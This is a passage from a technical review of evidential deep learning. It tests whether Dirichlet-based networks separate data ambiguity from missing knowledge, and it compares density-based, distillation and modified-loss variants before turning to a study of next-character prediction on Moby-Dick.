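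The theorem is only that, for any source of data, the output and the reference differ for some λ and some input, so a well-chosen λ could still make them match. Shen and colleagues mostly rule this out with their formula for the target. The target's width depends on λ and the true class probabilities, while the reference normally narrows as N grows, so a λ that fits at one sample size will be wrong at another.

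### The one-dimensional experiment

To measure the mismatch, Jürgens and colleagues built a problem with a single input x and two classes. The true probability of one class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They tested on inputs from 0 to 1, so half the test range had no training data. For the reference, they trained a small network on each of 100 fresh datasets. They did this for N = 100, 500 and 1,000, and trained evidential networks of the same architecture for comparison.

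With the unpenalised expected cross-entropy, the evidential network's 95% interval was so narrow that it was almost a single point. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference across the sample sizes, especially where there was no training data. By the formula for the target, λ = 0.01 gives every familiar input 100 units of evidence, equivalent to 100 tosses. With only 100 training points spread along a curve that the network has to learn, it is hard to see how any one input could have that much evidence.

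The average distance between the output and the reference stayed fairly high for λ values from 0 to 0.5, both with and without nearby training data. Changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference to this pattern.

In another experiment, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs, changing only the random starting weights. With the unpenalised expected loss, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing when training stopped. With the marginal likelihood loss, the parameters varied widely from run to run, so the same data could lead to very different reports of missing knowledge. A penalty reduced both problems. They conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training, which is useful but has little to do with measuring ignorance.

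### Is it enough to get the order right?

Jürgens and colleagues accept that many applications need only a ranking. They suggest that evidential scores might roughly estimate how common an input's internal features were in training, though they say this needs more research.

That reply supports using evidential networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that the loss trains them to report their ignorance. If a loss can't favour a wider report for coin B than for coin A, it gives no reason to expect the network to get even the order of the two right. When evidential networks do rank unfamiliar inputs well, the ranking must come from how they extrapolate.

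### What retraining leaves out

Jiménez and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the reference distribution, asked how much of the missing knowledge such comparisons capture. They divide a predictor's expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the ambiguity in the data. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many retrainings, and variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average. Bias and variance count as missing knowledge because more data or a better model could reduce them.

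Variance has two sources, the choice of training data and the randomness of training, which comes from the starting weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary ensemble trains all its members on the same data, so it captures only the second. Jiménez and colleagues therefore extended the reference distribution to include both. For an artificial problem of predicting a number, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The table compares the average variance of these networks with what several methods reported.

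| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The ensemble and dropout underestimated the variance, but their estimates correctly fell as the data grew. Those from evidential regression, a version of the method for numerical targets, rose instead. Their average happened to match the reference at 500 points, so a test at only that sample size would have made the method look accurate. Classification uses different losses, so these figures don't carry over to it, but methods there also need to be tested at more than one sample size.

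Jiménez and colleagues repeated the comparison on New York taxi trip durations. They split 1.2 million trips into 100 training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random starts. An ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, close to the variance from random starts, which is the part it can detect.

Retraining can't reveal bias, however many datasets we draw. If every retrained network mistakes a barred 7 for a 4, their agreement makes the reference narrow around the wrong answer. In the artificial problem with 100 points, the ensemble's systematic error averaged 0.147, while its reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.08.

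For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately and treating any estimate of missing knowledge as a lower bound. But some estimates in their own results were too high to be lower bounds. At 100 points, two approximate Bayesian methods reported variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far more than the reference variance and the systematic error could account for.

### Testing for avoidable error

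The regret test proposed by Paplhám and colleagues does count bias, because it compares a network's predictions with the true class probabilities instead of with other networks' predictions. Suppose the network predicts an even split for two images. For the first, the true probabilities are also even, so the expected logarithmic loss of 0.693 nats is unavoidable and the regret is zero. For the second, the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The network's expected loss is still 0.693, but a perfect predictor's would be 0.325, so the regret is the difference, 0.368.

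Paplhám and colleagues score a measure by letting the network decline the inputs on which it is highest and computing the average regret on the rest. They repeat this for every possible share of declined inputs and combine the results into one number, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. In CIFAR-10H, the true probabilities are estimated from about fifty human labels per image.

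A high value isn't necessarily a mistake when regret is zero. If coin B turns out to be fair, a prediction of one half has zero regret, but the forecaster was still right to be unsure. The test is therefore fair to a measure only over many inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues prefer it to the usual tests because even a perfect score on those tests measures something else. The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks each input by how much more common it is in the unfamiliar source than in the training source. That ratio doesn't involve the labels or the network's predictions. The network can handle an image perfectly even if it comes from a new source.

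In active learning, a system chooses which inputs to have labelled next. The best choice is the input whose label most improves the retrained network across all inputs. A single bizarre digit may have very high regret, but labelling it helps with almost nothing else. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing the inputs to label according to their true regret. On most of the image datasets they tried, from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, this did about as well as random choice or worse, though it did help on a set of faces labelled by apparent age. Since choosing by true regret can do worse than choosing at random, a poor result in active learning is only weak evidence that a method measures regret badly.

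This fits how differently the tests ranked the fourteen methods, including evidential networks, on CIFAR-10H. The rank correlation with the regret test was 0.18 for detecting unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10, 0.04 for very different ones and 0.18 for active learning. Two runs of the regret test with different random seeds correlated at 0.93, so instability in that test alone doesn't explain the low correlations. The tests agreed more in other settings. On the faces, the correlations with detection were 0.64 and 0.47, and on CIFAR-10H they rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 under two other losses. Correlations over only fourteen methods are rough.

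The regret test has its own weakness on CIFAR-10H, where a score for total uncertainty could do very well without separating ambiguity from ignorance. Regret made up about 69% of the networks' expected loss there, and ranking the images by either quantity gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Separation affects the result only where the two rankings differ, as they did on a set of tree photographs when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels. In that case, regret was only 23% of the expected loss.

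Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether two estimates are better than one. They proved that a system that must limit both its expected loss and its regret should decline inputs according to a weighted sum of true ambiguity and true regret. A method that separates the two well should therefore come closer to the best possible trade-off by combining its estimates than by using either alone. On the two datasets where expected loss and regret differed most clearly, combining the estimates closed only 4% and 9% of the remaining gap to that trade-off for the median method.

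## Which changes to the method restore the separation?

Some changes restore the separation in theory, but the published experiments don't show that any of them fully achieves it. A loss that scores each output against one label doesn't train a network to indicate how much data supports its prediction, so that information has to come from another source. Researchers have tried to get it from examples of unfamiliar inputs, estimates of how much training data lies near each input, and the predictions of many separately trained models. Others have kept a single network and changed its loss or the kind of distribution it outputs.

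Two tests apply to all of these changes. In the data test, the network should report less missing knowledge as the training set gains examples like the input. In the ambiguity test, the network should report the same amount of missing knowledge for an ambiguous input as for a clear one if the training set contains the same number of examples like each.

| Source of information | Data test | Ambiguity test |
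|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar examples | fails | passes in theory with one of two losses |
| Density estimates | passes in theory if the amount of data enters the formula | passes in theory if the density estimate is accurate |
| Many trained models | one version passed in experiments | depends on the models |
| New loss or output distribution | no guarantee, though one variant reportedly passes | no guarantee |

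### Training on unfamiliar examples

Malinin and Gales train prior networks on two sets of examples. For a familiar example, the target is a Dirichlet with a large fixed amount of evidence, ν, for the labelled class and none for the others. For an unfamiliar example, the target is the flat Dirichlet. The loss sums the KL divergences between the outputs and their targets, with a weight γ on the unfamiliar examples.

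Malinin and Gales later reversed the direction of the KL divergence in their loss, which changes the result because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Shen and colleagues give both forms, and a short calculation from them shows the effect on ambiguous inputs. Suppose the label of a familiar two-class input is a fair coin flip, and ν = 100. Half of the input's targets are Dir(101, 1) and half are Dir(1, 101). With the later loss, the best output is Dir(51, 51), which has the same concentration as the output for a clear input. With the original loss, the output has to cover both targets, which lie at opposite ends of the range, so the best output is about Dir(0.21, 0.21). Its concentration is even lower than that of the flat Dirichlet. The original loss therefore makes an ambiguous input look less familiar than an unfamiliar one, while the later loss passes the ambiguity test in theory.

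Both versions fail the data test, because ν stays the same however many familiar examples there are.

The results also depend on which unfamiliar examples the engineer picks. Suppose the familiar and unfamiliar sets overlap, and w is the familiar set's share of the training weight near some input. Under the later loss, the best output has w × ν units of evidence. With ν = 100 and γ = 1, an input that is nine times as common in the unfamiliar set gets 10 units. The network becomes good at detecting that particular set because it learns the ratio that Paplhám and colleagues identify as the ideal detection score. But the loss doesn't constrain the output for inputs found in neither set. If a digit classifier is trained with letters as its unfamiliar examples, its output for a photograph of a cat still depends on how it extrapolates.

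Training on extra, unfamiliar examples greatly improved detection in the image and text experiments that used generated outliers or Wikipedia sentences, but it seems to have worsened detection in Shen and colleagues' tests of the later prior network. When the familiar data were CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar training examples came from CIFAR-100, the network's AUROC averaged 0.76 over four other image collections. A network trained with a closely related loss and no unfamiliar examples averaged 0.94. When the familiar data were CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar training examples came from TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs. The network's AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet photographs was still only 0.62.

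Shen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch of examples. Detection improved when they removed these layers. They think the layers' effect explains why different groups have reported such different results for prior networks. Having to remove them limits the method's use, since many large image classifiers rely on batch normalisation.

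### Using density as a count

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann developed Posterior Network in 2020 to avoid the need for unfamiliar examples. A network first turns the input into a short list of features. A separate model for each class then estimates how densely that class's training examples cover this part of the feature space. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the Dirichlet parameters are

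α_k = 1 + N_k × (density of class k at the input's features)

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. An input far from all the training data should have a density near zero for every class and get a nearly flat Dirichlet.

Posterior Network's formula includes the amount of data, but the model is trained with one of the losses whose target evidence is 1/λ for every familiar input. That target stays the same if the training set becomes ten times larger, so training has to offset the larger counts by changing the features or densities.

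Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, bring in density only after training. They start from a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Both a softmax network and the 2018 method were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents, and they were confident about points far from either one. Yoon and Kim's method, DAEDL, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and finds the log density of a new input. It rescales this to a number s between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training data, and multiplies the class scores by it:

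α_k = exp(s × z_k)

Suppose the scores are (6, 0). At the highest density, s = 1, the output is Dir(403, 1) and the first class gets 99.8%. At s = 0.5, the output is Dir(20, 1) and the first class gets 95%. At s = 0, the output is Dir(1, 1) and each class gets 50%. Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction approaches an even split as an input moves away from the data, which is sensible behaviour for a detector.

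But s doesn't include the number of training examples, so it would stay about the same if the training set were ten times as large and drawn from the same source. DAEDL therefore has no mechanism for passing the data test. It also keeps the 2018 loss, including the penalty that removes evidence from ambiguous inputs, so it may fail the ambiguity test too.

Carlotti and colleagues go further and drop the evidential loss. Their method, DIP-EDL, trains an ordinary classifier and a density estimator separately, then combines them:

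α_k = 1 + n × d(x) × p_k(x)

Here n is the size of the training set, d(x) is the estimated density at the input x, and p_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k. The reasoning is that the number of training examples in a small region around x should be proportional to n × d(x), and a share p_k(x) of them should belong to class k.

In this example, we treat d(x) as the share of the training data similar to x. The table gives the outputs for three two-class inputs at two training-set sizes.

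| Input | Similar share of the data | Output, n = 1,000 | Vacuity | Output, n = 100,000 | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (99/1) and common | 1% | Dir(10.9, 1.1) | 0.17 | Dir(991, 11) | 0.002 |
| ambiguous (50/50) and common | 1% | Dir(6, 6) | 0.17 | Dir(501, 501) | 0.002 |
| clear (99/1) and rare | 0.01% | Dir(1.1, 1.0) | 0.95 | Dir(10.9, 1.1) | 0.17 |

The formula passes both tests. Vacuity is the same for the clear and the ambiguous common inputs, and it falls as data accumulates. The rare input needs 100 times as much data to reach the same vacuity as the common ones. If all the new examples were of common kinds, the rare input's share would shrink as n grew, and its evidence would stay the same, as it should. Carlotti and colleagues also prove that the output narrows to the true class probabilities if both estimates converge to their true values.

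### How well does the density method work?

On MNIST, Carlotti and colleagues' method classified 99.5% of digits correctly. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was above 0.999, both for Japanese characters and for letters from many alphabets, although DAEDL did almost as well. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 and on telling galaxies from quasars by their light spectra, with stars as the unfamiliar inputs.

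| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Spectra accuracy | AUROC, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 89.3% | 0.68 |
| DAEDL | 88.8% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 77.1% | 0.57 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 73.3% | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 89.3% | 0.74 |

DIP-EDL roughly matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a single classifier, but it is clearly worse than the ensemble at detecting stars. Its lead over DAEDL and Posterior Network is harder to interpret, because those methods used their own network architectures on CIFAR-10, while DIP-EDL and the ensemble used the same one. Shen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 with Posterior Network for house numbers, well above the 0.78 in this table.

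Carlotti and colleagues also removed each part of the formula in turn. Without the density term, every input gets exactly n units of evidence, so vacuity can't distinguish any of them and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 necessarily fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Without the classifier, accuracy fell to 10% but the AUROC stayed the same, at 0.90 and 0.97. Without n, detection and accuracy were unchanged, but the predicted probabilities became almost even. All of the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images therefore comes from the density estimator, and the Dirichlet adds nothing to it.

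The DIP-EDL experiments tested accuracy, the quality of the predicted probabilities and detection. None included inputs known to be ambiguous or measured how vacuity changes with the amount of training data, so the method's success on the data and ambiguity tests remains theoretical.

### Is the density really a count?

In high-dimensional spaces, estimated log densities can fall below −1,000, and a computer rounds the corresponding densities to zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of the training set's log densities, divide by their standard deviation, and then exponentiate.

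After this rescaling, a CIFAR-10 photograph with an average log density has a density of exp(0) = 1. The training set has 40,000 photographs, so this photograph gets 40,000 units of evidence, as if every training photograph were a copy of it. A photograph whose log density is five standard deviations below the average gets about 270 units, and one ten standard deviations below gets about 2.

The rescaling also makes the evidence for an input depend less on how much training data lies near it. Suppose the log densities have a standard deviation of 50, and an engineer doubles a set of digits by adding only ordinary sevens. The density at a barred 7 should halve, which would cancel the doubling of n and leave its evidence unchanged. After the rescaling, halving the density lowers the evidence by only about 1.4%. The barred 7 therefore gets almost twice as much evidence as before, although no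 barred sevens were added.

Detection scores can't reveal this problem. Carlotti and colleagues multiplied the evidence by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 did not change. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rescaled log densities, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They take this as a sign of robustness, which it is for detection, but noise of that size would hide most differences between common and rare familiar inputs. Someone choosing examples to label needs to see those differences.

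Density estimates can also make ambiguous inputs look unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, DIP-EDL fits one Gaussian to each class's features, as DAEDL does. Suppose two classes have centres eight standard deviations apart along one feature. The estimated density halfway between them is about 1/1,500 of the density at either centre. If the network maps ambiguous inputs to this halfway point, they will seem rare unless the training set contains enough of them to widen the Gaussians.

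### When density estimates fail

A density estimate can be accurate in feature space and still fail to identify unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues trained Posterior Network with only two features so that they could plot them. The estimated density was high where familiar images lay and low elsewhere. But the network gave unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse, so their estimated density was high too. This can happen because training doesn't reward a classifier for keeping information it doesn't need to distinguish its own classes, even if that information would reveal an unfamiliar image.

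Yoon and Kim use spectral normalisation, which limits how far apart a network can move the features of two similar inputs. This prevents small, meaningless changes to an image from causing large changes in density. But spectral normalisation alone doesn't stop different inputs from ending up with the same features.

The worst detection results in Shen and colleagues' comparison came from a later version of Posterior Network that uses one density model for all classes. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and mutual information was used as the uncertainty score, its AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.26 for the four collections of unfamiliar images, which means they usually scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test images. With differential entropy, the AUROC rose to between 0.55 and 0.70.

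In Carlotti and colleagues' experiments, the network often stayed confident about unfamiliar photographs on CIFAR-10, but not about unfamiliar characters on MNIST. They attribute this to density being harder to estimate in a higher-dimensional space. That can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 estimator worked in fewer dimensions (640 features) than the MNIST one (784 pixels). The two tasks also used different kinds of density model, and photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits.

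### Distilling many models into one

Another approach, called distillation, trains the network on distributions over class probabilities. An engineer trains many ordinary classifiers and records their predicted class probabilities for each training image. A single evidential network then learns to output the Dirichlet that best fits those predictions. The argument against single-label losses doesn't apply here because the network learns from a set of probability vectors for each image.

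Suppose five classifiers give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.45. The best-fitting Dirichlet is about Dir(25, 25). If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the best fit is about Dir(0.62, 0.62). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the second is far wider because the classifiers disagree more. If all five predict exactly 0.5, the fit keeps improving as the evidence grows without limit.

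Shen and colleagues compare three sources of predictions:

- Ensemble distillation uses the members of an ordinary ensemble.
- Dropout distillation uses repeated dropout passes through one network.
- Bootstrap distillation, their own proposal, trains each network on a different random 80% of the training data.

Each of the three sources supplied 100 predictions per image. In every case, the predictions were first smoothed towards an even split, and the smoothing was then gradually removed. The paper describes this as the key to making the training work.

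Bootstrap distillation passed the data test because its estimate of missing knowledge fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike the estimates from ordinary evidential methods. This is the clearest experimental success of any of the changes.

The amount of uncertainty may still be wrong. For a coin tossed 1,000 times, the share of heads in a random 80% of the tosses has a standard deviation of about 0.008, half the 0.016 expected across fresh sets of 1,000 tosses. The estimate looks more certain than it is because the subsets overlap so much. A Dirichlet fitted to the shares from these subsets would have a concentration of about 4,000 instead of 1,000. With neural networks, random starting weights add further disagreement, so the estimated uncertainty could be too low or too high.

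A second possible problem is that the evidential network learns from the original networks' predictions for the training images. About 80 of the 100 original networks were trained on any given image and its label, so they should agree more on that image than on a new one like it. Distillation uses no unfamiliar images, so the evidential network has to extrapolate for them, and its output may not match how much the original networks disagree.

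Shen and colleagues did not test distillation on inputs with known ambiguity. A network that copies an ensemble will also copy any error the ensemble's members share, as well as the strong correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two estimates.

### Does distillation improve detection?

Shen and colleagues conclude that distillation has a clear advantage over other evidential methods, and their figures support this for some versions. The table gives the average AUROC over four collections of unfamiliar images, scored by mutual information.

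| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Expected cross-entropy, penalty on all evidence | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Squared-error method | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Posterior Network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Later prior network | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Bootstrap distillation beat the ordinary methods on both datasets. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.95, only slightly better than that of the expected cross-entropy. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary methods scored lower. But dropout distillation did worse than the squared-error method on both datasets, and its AUROC for distorted CIFAR-100 images was 0.32, worse than guessing. The quality of the predictions being distilled therefore matters more than distillation itself.

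Distillation did not clearly help networks detect their own mistakes. On CIFAR-100, bootstrap distillation reached an AUROC of 0.83 when scored by entropy, while the squared-error method reached 0.85. But the distilled network was slightly more accurate, at 65.4% against 62.9%.

The main drawback is the amount of training. The ensemble and bootstrap versions need 100 trained classifiers before distillation can start, and an engineer who wants the uncertainty to reflect new data has to retrain them. Detection improved as Shen and colleagues raised the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes a single pass, so the method best suits systems that make many predictions between updates.

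### Changing the loss

If a new loss scores each output against one label and its settings stay fixed, fully minimizing it can't make a single network pass the data test. The network's estimate of its missing knowledge might still fall as data accumulates, but only because of how training falls short of the optimum.

Deng and colleagues' 2023 Fisher-information method uses one such loss. Shen and colleagues describe it as replacing the ordinary Gaussian noise assumed by squared error with noise that depends on the network's output. Their formula gives the squared error for class k a weight of ψ′(α_k), the slope of the digamma function at α_k. This weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and about 0.01 for a class with 100 units, so errors on classes with little evidence count far more. A second term discourages the network from lowering the weights by producing more evidence.

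Shen and colleagues' theorem about fixed targets doesn't cover this loss, because a term they treat as constant now depends on the output. They still expect the method to learn an arbitrary target, since nothing in it represents uncertainty about the model. In their tests, its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on CIFAR-100, close to the ordinary methods. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly better than all the others at detecting its own mistakes. These tests don't measure whether it separates ambiguity from missing knowledge.

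Tang and colleagues' VI-EDL penalises evidence for every class, which removes the main reason that the 2018 loss gives ambiguous inputs high vacuity. It still fails the data test in theory, because its penalty weight β fixes the target in the same way as λ. Its last layer, which compares the image's features with a reference direction for each class, computes the evidence as

e_k = softplus(γ × (cosine − m))

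where the cosine of the angle between the features and the reference direction is 1 for a perfect match, and γ and m are numbers learned in training. If γ = 20 and m = 0.2, a perfect match gives 16 units of evidence. An image halfway between two classes at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each and gets about 10 units for both. The ambiguous image then has more total evidence than the clear one, so this layer at least doesn't force ambiguous inputs to look unfamiliar. Tang and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar images and noise, along with driving scenes.

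Chen and colleagues' Re-EDL trains only the Dirichlet's mean, so its loss doesn't determine the concentration for an ambiguous two-class input. They tested Re-EDL on standard image collections and video, with noisy inputs, and with few training examples per class. As with VI-EDL, these tests measure accuracy and detection more than separation.

### A more flexible distribution

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim argue that the Dirichlet itself is too restrictive. They replace it with a mixture of K Dirichlets, one per class. The network outputs the usual parameters α, a set of class weights w_1, …, w_K that add up to one, and an extra amount of evidence τ. The distribution is

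w_1 × Dir(α with τ added to class 1) + … + w_K × Dir(α with τ added to class K)

This distribution is an ordinary Dirichlet when τ = 1 and the weights are proportional to α, but other settings can give it several peaks. With α = (1, 1), equal weights and τ = 20, it is half Dir(21, 1) and half Dir(1, 21), which means that the input almost certainly belongs to one class but the network doesn't know which. An ordinary Dir(11, 11) has the same mean, but its single peak is at an even split between the classes.

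If a scrawl is equally likely to be labelled 4 or 9, its true class probabilities are one half each, and a well-informed network should output a single narrow peak there. Two peaks near the corners represent missing knowledge, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails when nobody has checked which. Yoon and Kim mix up these two kinds of uncertainty when they consider several peaks particularly useful for ambiguous inputs. Their own variance measure is consistent with this distinction, since it is 0.42 for the two-peaked distribution and only 0.02 for Dir(11, 11), which has a single peak at one half.

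The loss adds the expected squared error to the squared distance between the label and the class weights, with no penalty on evidence. A perfectly trained network would therefore match both its mean and its class weights to the true probabilities and then increase α without limit. The missing knowledge it reports would tend to zero for every familiar input, however little data it had. In practice, spectral normalisation keeps the outputs from growing that far. The paper reports that missing knowledge falls as data increases, which would pass the data test, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

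The paper also comes closer than the others to testing ambiguity. Yoon and Kim trained the standard evidential method and their own on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary and ambiguous digits, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Under the standard method, the uncertainty values for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily, and some ordinary digits also had high values. This fits the prediction that the 2018 loss makes ambiguous inputs look unfamiliar, even when the training set contains many of them.

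The flexible method separated the three groups: missing knowledge was lowest for ordinary digits, higher for ambiguous ones and highest for clothing. Yoon and Kim treat this order as ideal. It helps someone who wants to detect clothing, but it doesn't pass the ambiguity test, because the ambiguous digits were as common in training as the ordinary ones. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap between ambiguous and ordinary digits. For two ordinary Dirichlets with the same concentration, variance is about 25 times higher for an even split than for a 99/1 split. Measuring both groups by concentration as well would show whether the network itself treats ambiguous digits as less familiar.

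## Does the separation hold in language models?

Nobody has yet shown that evidential methods can separate ambiguity from missing knowledge in language models. Only one study covered here could check a language model's evidence against exact counts of its training data. In that study, the network learned almost nothing about those counts from the standard evidential loss, and training on the counts themselves worked better. Evidential methods for large language models have made confidence more accurate and caught more wrong answers, but their experiments didn't test ambiguity separately from missing knowledge.

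### Why next-token prediction is a hard case

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Each step is a classification task with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Most photographs in a standard image collection have one clear label, but most sentences can continue in several ways, and more training data won't reduce these to one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, notes that one prompt for a story or a conversation can have many equally valid responses.

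A low probability can mean that the model has learned several good answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. Its top choice, Barack, had a probability of only 0.377, because other names were also correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, the top choice had a very high probability, which they attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

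Vocabulary size is a further problem. The 2018 design ties confidence to concentration, so with LLaMA-2's 32,000-token vocabulary, a 99% prediction would need a concentration of about 3.2 million. Researchers have avoided this by computing the concentration separately or by applying the method to far fewer classes.

### A novel with known counts

Wang trained small networks to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The training text has about a million characters, drawn from a set of 48, so counting how often each eight-character context occurs is easy. There are 511,526 different contexts, which occur about twice each on average. The count directly measures how much training data the network has had for a context, which image datasets don't provide.

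Most of the networks had separate outputs for the mean m and the concentration S, with α_k = S × m_k, so that changing S left the prediction alone. Some also trained on the counts. For a context that occurs n times, the extra loss was

[log S − log(4.8 + n)]²

where 4.8 is the lowest concentration the network can output. Wang withheld this loss from 20% of the contexts, although the network still learned to predict the characters that follow them. To do well on those contexts, it had to generalise from the other counts.

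A raw correlation between concentration and count could be misleading, because networks tend to be more confident about contexts they have seen often, so Wang used a partial rank correlation that controlled for the entropy and the top probability. A second test used 204 pairs of withheld contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence. In each pair, one context occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times. A pair counted as a success if the network gave the more frequent context a higher concentration.

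The table shows averages over five random seeds. The last column is the AUROC when vacuity is used to detect contexts in later chapters that never occur in the training text.

| Training | Accuracy | Partial correlation | Pairs won | AUROC, unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, S untrained | 48.7% | 0.001 | 52% | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy and counts | 48.3% | 0.201 | 82% | 0.77 |
| Evidential loss | 44.5% | 0.001 | 53% | 0.51 |
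| Evidential loss and counts | 44.1% | 0.022 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Evidential loss, α_k = e_k + 1 | 48.9% | −0.036 | 55% | 0.52 |

The evidential loss here was the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty. It did no better than leaving S untrained, which fits the theory.

Training on the counts raised the correlation to 0.201, which is still modest. The correlation was the same for withheld contexts as for those with count labels, so the network had not just memorised the counts. How it generalised is unclear. Wang checked whether it did best on contexts that shared a long ending with a labelled one, or that had similar internal features to other training contexts, but neither explained the result.

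For detecting unseen contexts, the AUROC was 0.772 with the count-trained vacuity and 0.490 with the entropy of an ordinary softmax network. Entropy was no better than guessing because a new string of letters can be as predictable as an old one. A search for the most similar of 50,000 stored contexts did about as well as vacuity, at 0.769, but it needed at least 600,000 stored numbers, while the concentration output adds only 65 parameters. Anyone who still has the training text can look the context up and get a perfect score, so vacuity is useful here mainly when that isn't practical.

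Adding the counts to the evidential loss worked poorly at the standard weight. When Wang raised the weight on the counts from 0.1 to 10 in a single-seed test, the correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.133 but accuracy fell from 43% to 34%, so the two objectives seem to compete.

### Where the counts don't help

The count-trained network ranked contexts better than it estimated their counts. Its typical error in the logarithm of the count was 0.575, a factor of about 1.8, while guessing the same count for every context gave an error of 0.304, a factor of about 1.4. Most contexts occur only a few times, so a constant guess near that value is rarely far off, though it can't rank contexts. On contexts that occur at least 20 times, the network was more accurate, with an error of 0.963 compared with 1.611 for the constant guess.

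Vacuity was also a poor guide to when the network should decline to predict. Wang sorted the test predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate as the network answered more and more of them, so a lower score is better. Entropy scored 0.283 and vacuity 0.515. Random sorting would score about 0.517, the network's overall error rate, so vacuity was hardly better than chance. When Wang tuned a weighted mix of the two scores on separate chapters, the best weight for vacuity was zero.

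A measure of missing knowledge has difficulty with deferral here because many mistakes come from ambiguity. About 56% of the errors were on contexts that occur in the training text. The context "of the s" is familiar, but the word could be "sea", "ship" or "sperm", so the network will often be wrong. By contrast, even a network that has seen few examples of "leviatha" should predict "n" next. A perfect measure would have the same difficulty on text like this. It might still help in deciding whether to collect more text, but Wang didn't test this.

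### A five-part test

Wang proposes five checks as the minimum for any claim that a network's concentration measures evidence:

- **Confidence control.** Concentration should correlate with the amount of evidence after removing the effect of confidence. Otherwise it may only repeat the prediction, much as the uncertainty of Davies and colleagues' film-review classifier gave away the predicted class.
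- **Matched pairs.** If two inputs have the same prediction and similar confidence, the one with more evidence should get the higher concentration.
- **Withheld labels.** If the network trains on evidence labels, the test should use inputs whose labels it never saw.
- **A constant baseline.** Estimated amounts of evidence should be closer to the truth than a single fixed guess.
- **A decision test.** The measure should improve some actual choice, such as when to defer.

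In an earlier pilot, the correlation looked strong on artificial data without linguistic structure. It fell to about zero once Wang added shared structure and controlled for confidence, so the controls matter. In the main study, the count-trained network passes the first three checks, fails the fourth on the full range of contexts, and fails the fifth.

The protocol doesn't test ambiguity. The main correlations also leave out most ambiguous contexts, because Wang kept only contexts that occur at least twice and are followed by the same character at least 90% of the time. In theory, the count-trained network should give ambiguous and clear contexts the same S if they occur equally often, since its target for S depends only on the count. The novel would be a good place to check this, because the characters that follow a context that occurs hundreds of times give a fair estimate of the true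 class probabilities, so both ambiguity and the amount of data are known.

The study is otherwise narrow, as Wang acknowledges, covering one novel, one way of dividing text into tokens and very small networks. An exact count can also treat a paraphrase of a familiar sentence as new. For a large language model, whose context may run to thousands of tokens, the count would nearly always be zero. Wang suggests alternatives such as counting training examples with similar meaning, and recommends choosing the label to suit the decision it will inform.

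### What counts as evidence in a large language model?

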